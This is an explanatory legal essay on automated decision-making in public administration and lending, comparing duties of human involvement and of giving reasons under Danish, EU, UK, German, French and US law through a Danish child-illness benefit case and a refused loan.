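# Human review and the duty to explain automated decisions

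## Human involvement and explanation: two separate requirements

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, draft or recommend decisions about individual people. Tax authorities use it to calculate what citizens owe, and other bodies use it to process applications for permits, credit, insurance and welfare benefits. Legislators want a person to take part in such decisions, and they want whoever issues a decision to explain it. Statutes and policy papers often present these requirements together, but a decision can meet one without meeting the other. A caseworker who refuses a benefit may write only that the applicant does not meet the conditions. A program can calculate a tax bill without human involvement and print every rule and amount behind the total.

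### From calculation to drafted letter

*What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) divides the software into rule-based systems, machine-learned systems and mixtures of both. Its examples come from a Danish benefit for parents of ill children, for which the municipality has to judge whether a child's illness is serious.

In a rule-based system, experts write the rules. They might make a table that sorts illnesses into serious and not serious, and add a rule that a statement from a family doctor or hospital counts as proof. Under another rule, the program uses such a statement only if the illness is missing from the table. Anyone can trace how the program got from the application to its answer, but somebody has to revise the table as doctors identify new illnesses and find new treatments.

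In a machine-learned system, an algorithm computes the rules instead of a person writing them. Developers give it a training set of past cases with known outcomes, and it computes rules that reproduce those outcomes as closely as it can. A very naive algorithm would approve an application only if an identical one had succeeded before, so it would wrongly reject every deserving case that was new in some detail. Practical algorithms therefore use a limited number of features, such as the name of the illness or the presence of a doctor's letter. A decision tree classifies a case through a sequence of questions about these features. A random forest builds many trees from randomly chosen features and can take a majority vote among them. A neural network passes weighted values through layers of connected units until the last layer produces a classification. A caseworker can follow a small decision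 tree that fits on a page, but can't understand a large network's decision by reading its weights.

A feature can predict past outcomes well even if it should not influence the decision. Olsen and colleagues mention gender, income and a characteristic use of punctuation in the case notes. An algorithm may rely on any of these because they correlate with approval in the training set, although no statute makes them relevant.

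Some systems produce a score or a classification and leave the rest to staff, while others draft the decision letter. The Copenhagen researchers favour drafting. In their approach, the program learns from earlier decisions and proposes a text that sets out the law, the facts and the reasoning, and a caseworker finishes and signs it.

People can be involved in such a system at several points. Experts write its rules or choose its training cases before any application arrives. Caseworkers enter the facts. A reviewer checks the output before the authority issues the decision, and an appeal reviewer may reconsider the decision afterwards. A "human in the loop" is a person who acts between the system's output and the decision taking effect. The term therefore covers the reviewer but not the expert, who may settle thousands of cases without seeing one. A reviewer who approves outputs without assessing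 them is rubber-stamping. Laws that require a human generally require more than this. They require meaningful human involvement, which is a part in the decision substantial enough to count under the law.

### What each requirement is for

The best-known requirement for human involvement is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects for them. In some of the exceptions, they still have a right to human intervention.

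Such rules reflect worries about control, responsibility and dignity. Where the law leaves room for discretion, somebody has to answer for how the authority used it, and an opaque program can leave nobody answerable. Dignity is a concern because software uses only a few recorded facts about a person (age, marital status, residence, income), and an applicant who deals only with software cannot explain their situation to anyone. Olsen and colleagues also list the fear that faulty data will produce false or discriminatory decisions. Human involvement helps prevent this only if the person involved knows enough to spot the fault.

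Of these, dignity is the hardest to satisfy without human involvement. In Verfassungsblog's *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022), three of the same four researchers concede that an applicant may accept a standard-form explanation from a person but distrust the same words from a machine. They class this as a behavioural obstacle, not a legal one. Still, it is a reason to involve a person, and improving the written explanation would not remove it.

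The duty to give reasons has its own history in administrative law. It requires an authority to state the law, the facts and the main considerations behind a decision. The duty grew out of the right to go to court, because a citizen can hardly contest a refusal, and a judge can hardly examine one, if nobody has stated the grounds. Giving reasons now also shows the public that a decision is lawful. It improves decisions before anyone challenges them, because an official who must write down the grounds has to test the facts against the legal conditions.

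*KlarRet 17* (2021), from Copenhagen's citizens' adviser (Borgerrådgiveren), emphasizes that the rules on giving reasons exist to help ensure that decisions are correct and rest on a relevant and sufficient basis. The reasons must be a true and adequate account of the circumstances and considerations that led to the decision, and a breach of the rules can make the decision invalid.

The duty requires a legal explanation, which connects a decision to the rules and facts that justify it. A causal explanation describes what produced the decision, whether in a machine's calculation or in a person's mind. When a caseworker refuses a benefit, nobody expects the authority to describe the caseworker's brain activity, education or career, and Olsen and colleagues argue that the mathematics inside a program is irrelevant for the same reason. An applicant could receive a fully accurate account of the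 mathematics and still not learn which condition they had failed to meet. However, the two kinds of explanation are not entirely independent. If the stated reasons must be true, an authority cannot decide on one ground and then defend the decision on another.

### Three models and two phases

The Copenhagen framework sorts decisions by who contributes to them. In a human-only decision (the "pure" model in the 2019 paper), a caseworker gathers the facts, compares the case with earlier ones, decides, and writes the letter without algorithmic help. In a hybrid decision, both a system and a person contribute, and the person's part can range from glancing at a score to rewriting a machine's draft line by line. A fully automated decision takes effect without a person contributing to it.

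A case can also pass through two phases. The decision phase produces the first decision, and the appeal phase covers any later reconsideration by the same body, a higher body or a court. Either phase can use any of the models, so a person may reconsider a program's refusal, or a program could in principle reconsider a refusal made by a person.

The two requirements are separate. Whether a human takes part varies from one model to the next and may change on appeal, but the information an applicant needs to understand and contest a refusal stays the same. Olsen and colleagues therefore hold that human intervention is subsidiary to the stronger requirement of a legal explanation.

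The researchers limit the scope of their claim. The 2019 paper concentrates on hybrid decisions because full automation could then handle only simple legal casework, a limit that has since loosened. The Verfassungsblog essay confines the model to decisions that officials prepare in writing and base on large numbers of similar past cases, such as those on land use, consumer complaints and certain benefits. The researchers are less sure that explanation works the same way in harder cases, and they accept that many decisions require a higher standard.

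### The case of Parent A

The benefit in their example replaces the earnings of a parent who stays at home to care for an ill or disabled child. Olsen and colleagues cite it as section 42 of the Danish Act on Social Services. It is now in section 87 of the Child's Act (*barnets lov*), which took effect on 1 January 2024. The substance did not change, as Denmark's national appeals board (Ankestyrelsen) notes in *Handicapsagsbarometret 2025* (2025), its review of how municipalities apply the rule.

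Under the current text in Retsinformation (2026), the state's online collection of legislation, a municipality must compensate a person who supports a child under 18 at home if the child has a substantial and permanent physical or mental impairment, or a serious chronic or long-term illness (*indgribende kronisk eller langvarig lidelse*). The impairment or illness must make care at home necessary, and it must be most expedient for the mother or father to provide that care. The payment is based on the parent's previous gross income, up to 34,055 kroner a month at the 2023 level.

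A ruling that the Danish appeals board, Ankestyrelsen, reprints in its *Juridisk serviceeftersyn* (2025) states that the illness must be both serious and long-term. A municipality therefore has to decide how badly the illness affects the child and how long it will last, and a claim based on illness fails if either condition is not met. The English version in the 2019 paper, "serious, chronic or long-term" illness, is less strict because it reads like three alternatives.

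Social- og Boligministeriet, the ministry responsible for the Act, defines the terms in its *Vejledning om hjælp og støtte til børn og unge med funktionsnedsættelse* (2024). An illness is serious if it has grave consequences in daily life. A chronic illness normally lasts several years, and in practice officials look at whether it will probably last for the rest of childhood. A long-term illness normally lasts a year or more, although the guidance does not rule out help for a shorter one. A child can qualify without a medical diagnosis, and having one does not decide the case. One family in the appeals board's review applied for a child with anxiety who was refusing to go to school. The doctor expected the anxiety to last six to twelve months. The municipality refused the application because the illness was not long-term, and the board agreed.

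In an example from Olsen and colleagues, Parent A cares for an ill child at home and applies for compensation. The municipality refuses, saying the illness does not qualify as "serious" under the Act. The example leaves the diagnosis open, so the same application can go through a human-only, a hybrid or a fully automated process.

The simplest of those processes, a table of illnesses, would be easy to program, but it would not fit the legal test, which depends on the consequences for the individual child's daily life. Ankestyrelsen considers it a legal defect when a municipality sets fixed rules that limit or exclude the individual assessment. A table could help a caseworker sort applications, but the municipality could not lawfully use it to decide Parent A's.

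Whatever the process, a proper refusal has to tell Parent A three things:

1. The legal grounds: section 87, and the condition in it that the illness must be serious.
2. The salient facts: what doctors, the school and the parent report about how the child manages from day to day.
3. What connects them: the interpretation or discretion that carried weight, in this case why the reported difficulties fall short of grave consequences in daily life.

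Danish statute law sets similar requirements. Sections 22 and 24 of the Public Administration Act, as reproduced in an older ombudsman's opinion on Retsinformation, require reasons with every written decision that does not fully grant the request. The reasons must refer to the legal rules, state the main considerations behind any use of discretion and, where necessary, summarize the facts.

A real refusal under an earlier numbering of the same rule shows how the parts fit together. The mother of a baby born ten weeks early, weighing 1,150 grams, asked for compensation for four to six months after her maternity leave. Her municipality refused, a regional board overruled it, and Ankestyrelsen (2002) reversed the regional board. The ruling cites the provision and its condition about serious illness. It then describes the baby's two months or so in hospital, treatment for immature lungs and low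 blood sugar, and later problems with weight and feeding. The most important part comes last, where the ruling connects these facts to the condition. Doctors had recommended care at home, and premature babies in general run a higher risk from infections, but neither point was enough because nobody had found a serious chronic or long-term illness in this child. The mother may well have disagreed, but she could see from this reasoning exactly what she would have to dispute.

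Applicants often get less than this. The Verfassungsblog essay describes the usual refusal as standard text that cites the rules, says vaguely that the information did not fit the criteria, and explains how to reapply or complain. The essay argues that software should meet the human standard of reason-giving, "no more, no less", but acknowledges that this could entrench officials' present reluctance to go into detail. Danish figures suggest that the worry is fair, and that the statute sets a better standard than the letters people actually receive. Ankestyrelsen examined 385 decisions on lost earnings from all 98 municipalities. In 250 of them, the applicant had not won in full, so the municipality had to give reasons. Those reasons were inadequate in 85 of the 250.

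Only 7 of the 85 defective decisions lacked a reference to the legal rules. In 30 the municipality had not adequately described the relevant facts, and in 21 it had not adequately explained how it used its discretion. One of the refusals resembles Parent A's. A parent wanted compensation for the shorter school days of a child with ADHD who was taking medication, and the municipality answered that the condition was not serious. It did not address whether to judge the condition with or without the medication, although the board has laid down specific rules on this. The board counted the omission as a defect in the reasons. The result was nevertheless right, because a doctor had reported that stopping the medication would put the child in no immediate danger of death or lasting impairment. On appeal the board would have upheld the refusal and supplied the missing reasons itself.

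## Finding which explanation duties apply, and what adding a human does to them

The municipality in the ADHD case owed the parent proper reasons because it had refused an application in writing. It would have owed the same reasons if software had drafted the letter or decided the case, because the Danish duty does not depend on how an authority reaches its decision. Some other duties do depend on how a decision is made. For example, a lender that lets software refuse loans must tell applicants something about the software's logic, but may no longer have to if an employee reviews each refusal.

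### A procedure for finding the duties

Legislators have put duties to explain into administrative law, data protection law, AI law and the laws of particular sectors. Several can apply to one decision, and they have different triggers. Someone designing or checking a process can find them in six steps:

1. Describe the decision: who issues it, in which country, whether that body is public or private, and what the decision does to the person.
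2. Describe the contributions. Note what the software produces (a score, a recommendation, a draft letter), whether people wrote its rules or an algorithm computed them, and what the reviewer does before the decision takes effect.
3. Collect the rules. For a public body, start with general administrative law. Then look at the law of the sector, and after that at data protection and AI law.
4. Find the words in each rule that trigger the duty. "Based solely on automated processing" is a much narrower trigger than "taken or supported by" a system. Many older rules do not mention automation at all.
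5. Check when each rule starts to apply, and whether it has a transitional period for systems already in use.
6. Repeat the fourth step for the other ways of organizing the decision, with the reviewer added or taken away.

The last step is easy to skip. An organization that adds a reviewer to satisfy one rule may not notice that this changes its duties under another.

### Duties that depend on full automation

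Article 22 of the GDPR permits a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where an organization relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health, the organization needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

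These conditions would make it hard to fully automate Parent A's case. The municipality has no contract with Parent A, and consent is hardly free if a family needs the money. The municipality would therefore need a statute that authorizes the automation. Because the claim depends on a child's illness, the statute would also have to meet the stricter test for health data.

Articles 13 to 15 add duties to inform. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organization collects data, from the person or from someone else. Article 15 lets the person ask for information at any time, including after a refusal, and the organization normally has a month to answer. Under all three, the organization must disclose any automated decision-making of the kind in Article 22, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and expected consequences of that decision-making for the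 person.

Scholars have argued about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Article 22 lists human intervention, a hearing and a challenge as safeguards, but not an explanation. Only recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision reached, and a recital cannot create a right by itself. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, argued that people could learn in general terms how a system worked, but not why it had decided their case as it did. *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), by Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, replied that information is meaningful only if it helps the person use their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. A general description of a scoring system would rarely do that. The EU's Court of Justice took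 a position closer to Selbst and Powles's in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), reading Article 15 as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied.

The ruling did not settle a second dispute, over which decisions the right covers. The duty to give information about the logic applies "at least in those cases", meaning the fully automated decisions in Article 22. On a broad reading, "at least" sets a minimum, so an organization may also owe the information when a person takes part in the decision. This reading fits the purpose of the right of access, which is to let people check whether an organization is using their data lawfully. A faulty score can do as much harm when a loan officer considers it as when the process is fully automated.

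The structure of the text favors the narrow reading, because the text introduces the information by referring to Article 22. Europe's data protection authorities took a similar view in guidelines revised in 2018, which described giving the information in other cases as good practice. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (2025), Peter Douglas, an ethicist at Monash University, also limits the right to solely automated decisions. The AI Act indirectly supports this reading, because its separate right to an explanation would have been less necessary if the GDPR already covered decisions in which software only assists. An applicant can still argue for the broad reading, but cannot count on winning.

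On the narrow reading, adding a human reviewer can reduce the affected person's right to an explanation. Suppose a lender's program refuses loan applications, and each applicant can ask how it used their data. The lender then hires people who examine every file and have the authority to change the result. If their involvement is genuine, the applicants lose the right to information about the program's logic, as well as the Article 22 rights to demand human intervention and contest the decision. The program and the data have not changed, and most of the refusals may not have either. A person now judges each application, but the GDPR does not oblige that person to tell the applicant what the judgement was. Applicants can still obtain a copy of their personal data, including any score the lender has stored.

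If a reviewer only signs a decision, it remains fully automated in law. Under the Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, even when a lender's own staff are involved, a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

UK law now has the same structure in plainer words. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, and the new safeguards have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Article 22C then requires the organization to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions mainly where they use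 sensitive data. Most others were previously restricted but are now allowed with safeguards. Article 22D lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful involvement and what does not, so the boundary may move without a new Act.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology have a similar gap. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, housing or loans, must comply from 1 January 2027. Consumers will be able to ask about its logic and how the business used its output. But the rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. That is a sensible test of human involvement, but a business that passes it owes the consumer less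 explanation.

### The pending change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to drop the general ban on fully automated decisions and make it easier to take them.

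Member states resisted the weakening of Article 22. By March it had disappeared from the first compromise text in the Council of the European Union, where their governments negotiate, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a commentary by a network of digital rights groups. An explanatory note from the Council, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed in April that the compromise kept the prohibition, its limited exemptions and its form as an individual right.

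The governments did keep one clarification from the Commission's proposal, in a recital about contracts. An organization may rely on the contract exemption only if the automated decision is "necessary". Under the recital in the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, this requirement does not prevent an organization from deciding by solely automated means when a human could decide instead.

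This would matter to a lender but not to a municipality, which does not award benefits by contract. The amendment would make it easier for a lender to remove its reviewers, but doing so would bring its refusals under Article 22. Its applicants would then gain the right to information about the logic and the right to ask for human intervention.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The June wording on Article 22 may not match that position, because the governments were still changing their minds. The April compromise had dropped a proposed article on using personal data for AI, but the approved text includes it again under a new number, according to noyb's *AI*, a critical commentary that the Austrian privacy group published on 23 October. Parliament had not settled its own position by then, and White,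 in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, an October report for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, noted that negotiations between the institutions could begin only once it had. Article 22 is therefore unchanged, and in December 2026 organizations have to follow it as the EU adopted it in 2016.

### Duties that apply whoever decides

Adding a human reviewer does not change the applicant's right to reasons under administrative law. Sections 22 and 24 of the Danish Public Administration Act set out the reasons Parent A must receive, and they do not distinguish between a caseworker's decision and a program's. If the authority gives its refusal orally, section 23 lets the applicant demand written reasons within 14 days.

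German law requires much the same content. Under section 39 of the Administrative Procedure Act, a written decision must state the essential factual and legal grounds for it, and where the authority had discretion, the reasons should also show the considerations it started from. However, while automation triggers a duty to explain under the GDPR, it can remove the duty to give reasons under section 39. An authority may leave out the reasons if it issues similar decisions in large numbers or with the help of automatic equipment, and the circumstances of the individual case do not call for reasons. Legislators wrote this exception with routine mass notices in mind, and it would be hard to apply to a contested judgement about a child's illness. For social benefits, the parallel rule in the Social Code lets the recipient demand the missing reasons within a year.

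In France, the Code on Relations between the Public and the Administration requires written reasons for several kinds of unfavourable decision, including the refusal of a benefit that people are entitled to if they meet the legal conditions. The reasons must state the legal and factual grounds for the decision.

The UK has no such general rule. The House of Lords confirmed this in *Doody* (1993), but also held that fairness can require reasons in a particular case, and that it required the Home Secretary to give them to the prisoners serving life sentences in that case. Many statutes require reasons for particular kinds of decision. For example, a person who receives a social security decision without reasons can generally ask for a written statement of them within a month. Where a duty exists, the courts expect understandable reasons that address the main points in dispute. So, in the procedure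 above, a British authority has to look for the duty in the legislation on the particular decision, while a Danish one can begin with the general Act.

The right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a duty to give reasons. The article covers only the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies, so it would not apply to a Danish municipality's decision under Danish benefit law. The Court of Justice requires reasoning clear enough for the person affected to understand the decision and for a court to review it.

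Private companies in Europe rarely have a comparable duty, but American lenders do. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant missed the required score or didn't meet internal standards. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to give the applicant information about the report and any score used.

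The official commentary on Regulation B also covers hybrid decisions, which combine scoring with human judgment and which most laws on reasons do not address. If an application fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If it passes the scoring and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the officer considered, even if the score used some of the same factors. A lender therefore cannot explain a refusal at one stage with a reason from the other. European law on reasons has no equally direct rule, although the Danish requirement that reasons be true supports a similar conclusion.

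### Duties triggered by a system's contribution

A newer group of laws ties the duty to explain to the use of an automated system, whether or not a human also takes part in the decision. The broadest is Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. It covers decisions that a deployer (the organization using the system) bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations", as Douglas quotes the article, of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

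Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A program that proposes whether Parent A's child has a "serious" illness would very probably belong to the first kind. The table of illnesses from the Copenhagen example might not, because the Act does not treat software as AI if it only executes rules that people wrote. In that case, the municipality would still have to give reasons under Danish law, but Article 86 would add no further duty.

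Article 86 can still apply when a human reviewer is added, because a person can also decide on the basis of a system's output. The design of the process can affect whether it applies, since under Article 6 of the Act a listed system is not high-risk if it does not materially influence the outcome, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting incoming documents. This exception does not cover systems that profile people. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and EU or national law can restrict it.

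It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The AI Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended it through a separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* calls the postponement of the high-risk rules perhaps the most consequential change. Those rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

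But under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the face of the text it has applied since 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns more generally that anyone who assumes the EU has extended every deadline may miss duties that already apply.

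The right may be much weaker than the date suggests. Article 86 applies to high-risk systems, but the rule that makes a listed system high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer could therefore argue that no system is high-risk before December 2027. The person affected could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

The transitional rule in Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. If a system was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act binds its operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that one unit lawfully on the market in time protects later units of the same type and model if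 the design stays the same. The rule's literal wording covers the whole Act, including Article 86. A lender with an unchanged scoring system could therefore rely on it to refuse an explanation, and a municipality could argue that it has until 2030.

The EU has postponed Article 26, which includes the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. For now, someone may have a right to ask about a system that the AI Act doesn't yet require anyone to disclose. Given these doubts, it would be prudent for organizations to answer Article 86 requests already and for applicants not to rest a case on that article alone.

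France has had a clearer rule for years. If an authority bases an individual decision even partly on algorithmic processing, it must say so in the decision. On request, it must explain how and to what extent the processing contributed, the data used and their sources, the parameters and weights applied to the person's situation, and the operations carried out. This duty still applies when a human reviews the decision. For fully automated decisions, France's data protection law also requires the authority to control the system well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it treated the person.

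The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who work through apps, such as those for food delivery or taxi rides. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so the fifth step of the procedure is to find the national act and its starting date. Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation of any decision "taken or supported by" an automated decision-making system, and to a contact person with whom they can discuss the facts and reasons. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. Article 10 also requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, so the platform must provide both a human decision-maker and an explanation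 for these decisions and can't substitute one for the other.

Borrowers have a comparable right under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026. Article 18 applies when a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, and it does not use the word "solely". The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express a point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive calls these three rights "human intervention", so an explanation is part of what the human has to provide. The directive does not cover mortgages, most loans above 100,000 euros, or borrowing for business purposes.

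### Parent A and a refused loan

The table sets out the duties by what triggers them. "Falls away" assumes that the person's involvement is real enough to count in law.

| Duty | Trigger | Effect of adding a human | Content owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 to 15, information about the logic | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Falls away on the narrow reading; disputed | Logic involved, significance and expected consequences |
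| GDPR Article 22, safeguards | The same, where the basis is a contract or consent | Falls away | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest |
| UK GDPR Article 22C | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Falls away | Information about the decision, representations, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| California's rules, from January 2027 | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Falls away | Logic, and how the business used the output |
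| Reasons in Denmark, Germany and France, and from EU bodies | In general, an unfavourable decision by a public authority | None, though Germany has an exception for some automated decisions | Law, facts and, where relevant, use of discretion |
| Reasons in the UK | A specific statute, or fairness in the particular case | None | Intelligible reasons on the main points in dispute |
| US adverse-action notice | Refusal of credit | Duty remains; the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed | Specific principal reasons |
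| AI Act Article 86 | Decision based on output from a listed high-risk system | None, if the output still materially influences the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| French rule on algorithms | Administrative decision based wholly or partly on algorithmic processing | Main duty remains; an extra duty for full automation falls away | Degree of contribution, data, parameters and weights, operations |
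| Platform Work Directive | Decision taken or supported by an automated system | None | Explanation, and written reasons for the most serious decisions |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessment involving automated processing of personal data | None | Explanation of the assessment, its logic and its effect on the decision |

For Parent A, the Danish duty to give reasons applies in all three models. If a caseworker refuses the application without algorithmic help, it is the only duty in the table that matters. If a machine-learned program drafts the refusal and a caseworker assesses it properly, Article 86 may also require an explanation of the program's role, although the municipality could argue that it has until 2030 to comply. The GDPR right to information about the program's logic probably does not apply in that case. It would apply to a fully automated refusal, provided the municipality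 had found a legal basis for one. Even with these additions, the letter would still have to connect the facts to the legal condition.

The refused loan is different because private lenders in Europe have no general duty to give reasons when the other rules don't apply. Suppose someone applies for 10,000 euros to repair a roof. If a loan officer refuses without any automated processing, the lender must tell the applicant about the refusal and, if it relied on a credit database, the result of that search, but it generally does not have to say why it refused. If software alone refuses the loan, the applicant can use both the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive. If a loan officer genuinely reviews the software's assessment, the applicant probably loses the GDPR right to information about the logic, but since November 2026 the directive has made up for that loss.

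That protection ends if the same person borrows the 10,000 euros as a self-employed roofer to buy a van, because the directive does not apply to business borrowing. The GDPR still applies because the roofer is an individual, but a genuine review by the loan officer probably removes the right to information about the logic. That leaves Article 86, though a lender whose scoring system was already in service can dispute that it applies. An American lender refusing the same business loan would have to give the specific principal reasons, at least if the roofer asked for them.

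## Why a reviewer's signature does not supply the explanation

Suppose Parent A's municipality uses a machine-learned program that reads applications and proposes an answer. For this child it proposes "not serious". A caseworker opens the file, agrees and signs a refusal. The signature shows who approved the refusal and confirms that the municipality is responsible for it, but it does not explain how the child manages from day to day or why the child's difficulties fall short of what section 87 requires.

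The caseworker could try to fix this by adding the missing sentences. Whether that is enough depends on what the duty to give reasons covers, what the caseworker knows, and whether the added sentences are true. Legal scholars disagree about how much the program's role in the decision matters to any of these.

### A legal explanation from any source

The Copenhagen researchers' argument runs as follows:

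1. The duty to give reasons requires a legal explanation: the rules, the relevant facts and the considerations that connect them.
2. A signature contains none of these, and neither does a statement that a person reviewed the case.
3. A text can contain all of them whether a caseworker or a program wrote the first draft.
4. Therefore human involvement is not enough to meet the duty, and the duty does not depend on it.

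The argument relies on the difference between a legal explanation, which someone can check by comparing the letter with the statute and the file, and a causal one, which they can check only by finding out what happened.

Olsen and colleagues argue that an authority could describe the caseworker's brain, the circuits between the keyboard and the hard drive, or the code of the word processor without connecting the refusal to its legal basis. They find it ironic to demand transparency from a neural network, which is loosely modelled on the brain, when nobody demands it from the brain. In their view, an opaque calculation behind a draft cannot by itself invalidate the decision.

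They also compare the reviewer to a professional translator who runs a text through Google Translate and then revises the draft. The tool's algorithm is secret, but this does not make the finished translation less valuable, because its value depends on its quality.

The comparison holds only if the reviewer is in the translator's position. A translator can read the original, so they can check every sentence of the draft without knowing how the tool produced it. A caseworker with the doctor's letter, the school's report and the ministry's guidance can check a draft refusal in much the same way. But someone who cannot read the original language could also polish and sign a machine translation without knowing whether it was accurate. A caseworker who receives only a probability, or a result based on data missing from the file, is closer to that position.

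The argument clearly rules out a letter telling Parent A only that the program assessed the illness and a caseworker agreed. Olsen and colleagues cite a decision by the Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman that did not involve software. A man was receiving compensation for lost salary because he was too ill to work. When he asked for an extension, his municipality refused, citing a new health declaration from his doctor. The Ombudsman criticized the municipality for not explaining how the new declaration differed from the old one, or how the difference led to the refusal. Citing a program's output would likewise not be enough to explain a decision.

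The claim that the source of a draft never matters is less secure. By the researchers' own account, Danish law requires the reasons to state correctly the grounds that led to the decision, and a reviewer cannot do that without knowing those grounds.

### What the reviewer has to know

A second argument starts from this need for knowledge:

1. To state what determined a decision, the reviewer has to know what determined it.
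2. If the reviewer simply adopts a system's output, whatever determined the output also determined the decision.
3. If the system is opaque, the reviewer cannot find out what determined the output.
4. Therefore the reviewer cannot state what determined the decision.

Opacity is still a problem. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reports in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that it is unclear why AI systems produce the results they do. A table of illnesses does not have this problem, because a caseworker can look up the row that decided the case.

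The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, applied similar reasoning to air travel in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). The case concerned a directive under which airlines send passengers' booking data to a national unit that looks for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The unit's software compares the data with databases or "pre-determined" criteria. If it finds a match, an official must review the match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit may pass it to the authorities that can act on it. The automated stage has a fairly substantial margin of error, so the official has to identify false positives and exclude discriminatory results.

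The Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that such technology could make the official's review redundant, because it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a hit. The passenger might also lose the right to an effective remedy in court, especially if they wanted to challenge the result as discriminatory.

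The directive already required a human reviewer, but the Court did not regard that as sufficient. It held that the unit must have clear and objective review criteria, so that officials can verify whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in a serious offence. The unit must document the human review as well as the automated processing. If reviewers find nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass on the hit. The authorities that receive a hit must, where applicable, prefer the result of the human review to that of the software.

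The Court also held that the authorities may withhold the criteria during the administrative procedure, but the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. The same applies to the criteria for the human review. Once the case is in court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and the operation of the programs. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless there is a threat to state security.

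This ruling does not settle Parent A's case. It interprets one directive on screening travellers, most of whom are not suspected of anything, and the ban depends on a word that section 87 does not contain. A program that developers train once and then leave unchanged may also fall outside the ban, since it does not alter its own criteria. But such a program can be just as opaque, and the Court's concern about reviewers would apply to it too.

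As Verfassungsblog (2023) noted, the exact scope of the ban is debatable. Two professors of administrative law, Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, regard the passage as arguably obiter, meaning a remark the Court did not need to make to decide the case. They read it as excluding technology that prevents human review because nobody can tell what information the system used, how it processed that information, by what criteria and with what result. They do not read it as a ban on machine learning. Their claim that the passage concerns final decisions made by AI is harder to accept, because the Court was discussing hits that an official still had to review. Its reasoning is therefore more relevant to hybrid decisions than they suggest.

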